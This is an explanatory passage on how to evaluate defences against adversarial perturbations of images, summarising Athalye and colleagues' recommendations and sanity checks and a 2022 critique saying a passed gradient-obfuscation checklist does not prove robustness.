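Athalye and colleagues recommend that developers state exactly what they claim, such as 90% accuracy when no pixel value changes by more than eight levels and the attacker knows everything about the model. Developers should then test the finished defence against attacks designed for it. If they try several attacks, a picture should count as safe only if every attack on it fails, since an attacker needs just one that works.

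An attacker who can change a picture without limit could replace it entirely, so any defence should fail every time. If some pictures survive such a test, the attack is probably faulty. The test is also suspect if random guessing finds harmful perturbations where a directed search found none.

Passing these checks doesn't prove that a defence is sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that researchers had begun to treat the checklist as sufficient, although it doesn't identify every case. A vendor that reports only a passed checklist therefore hasn't shown that its model would withstand an attacker who studied it.
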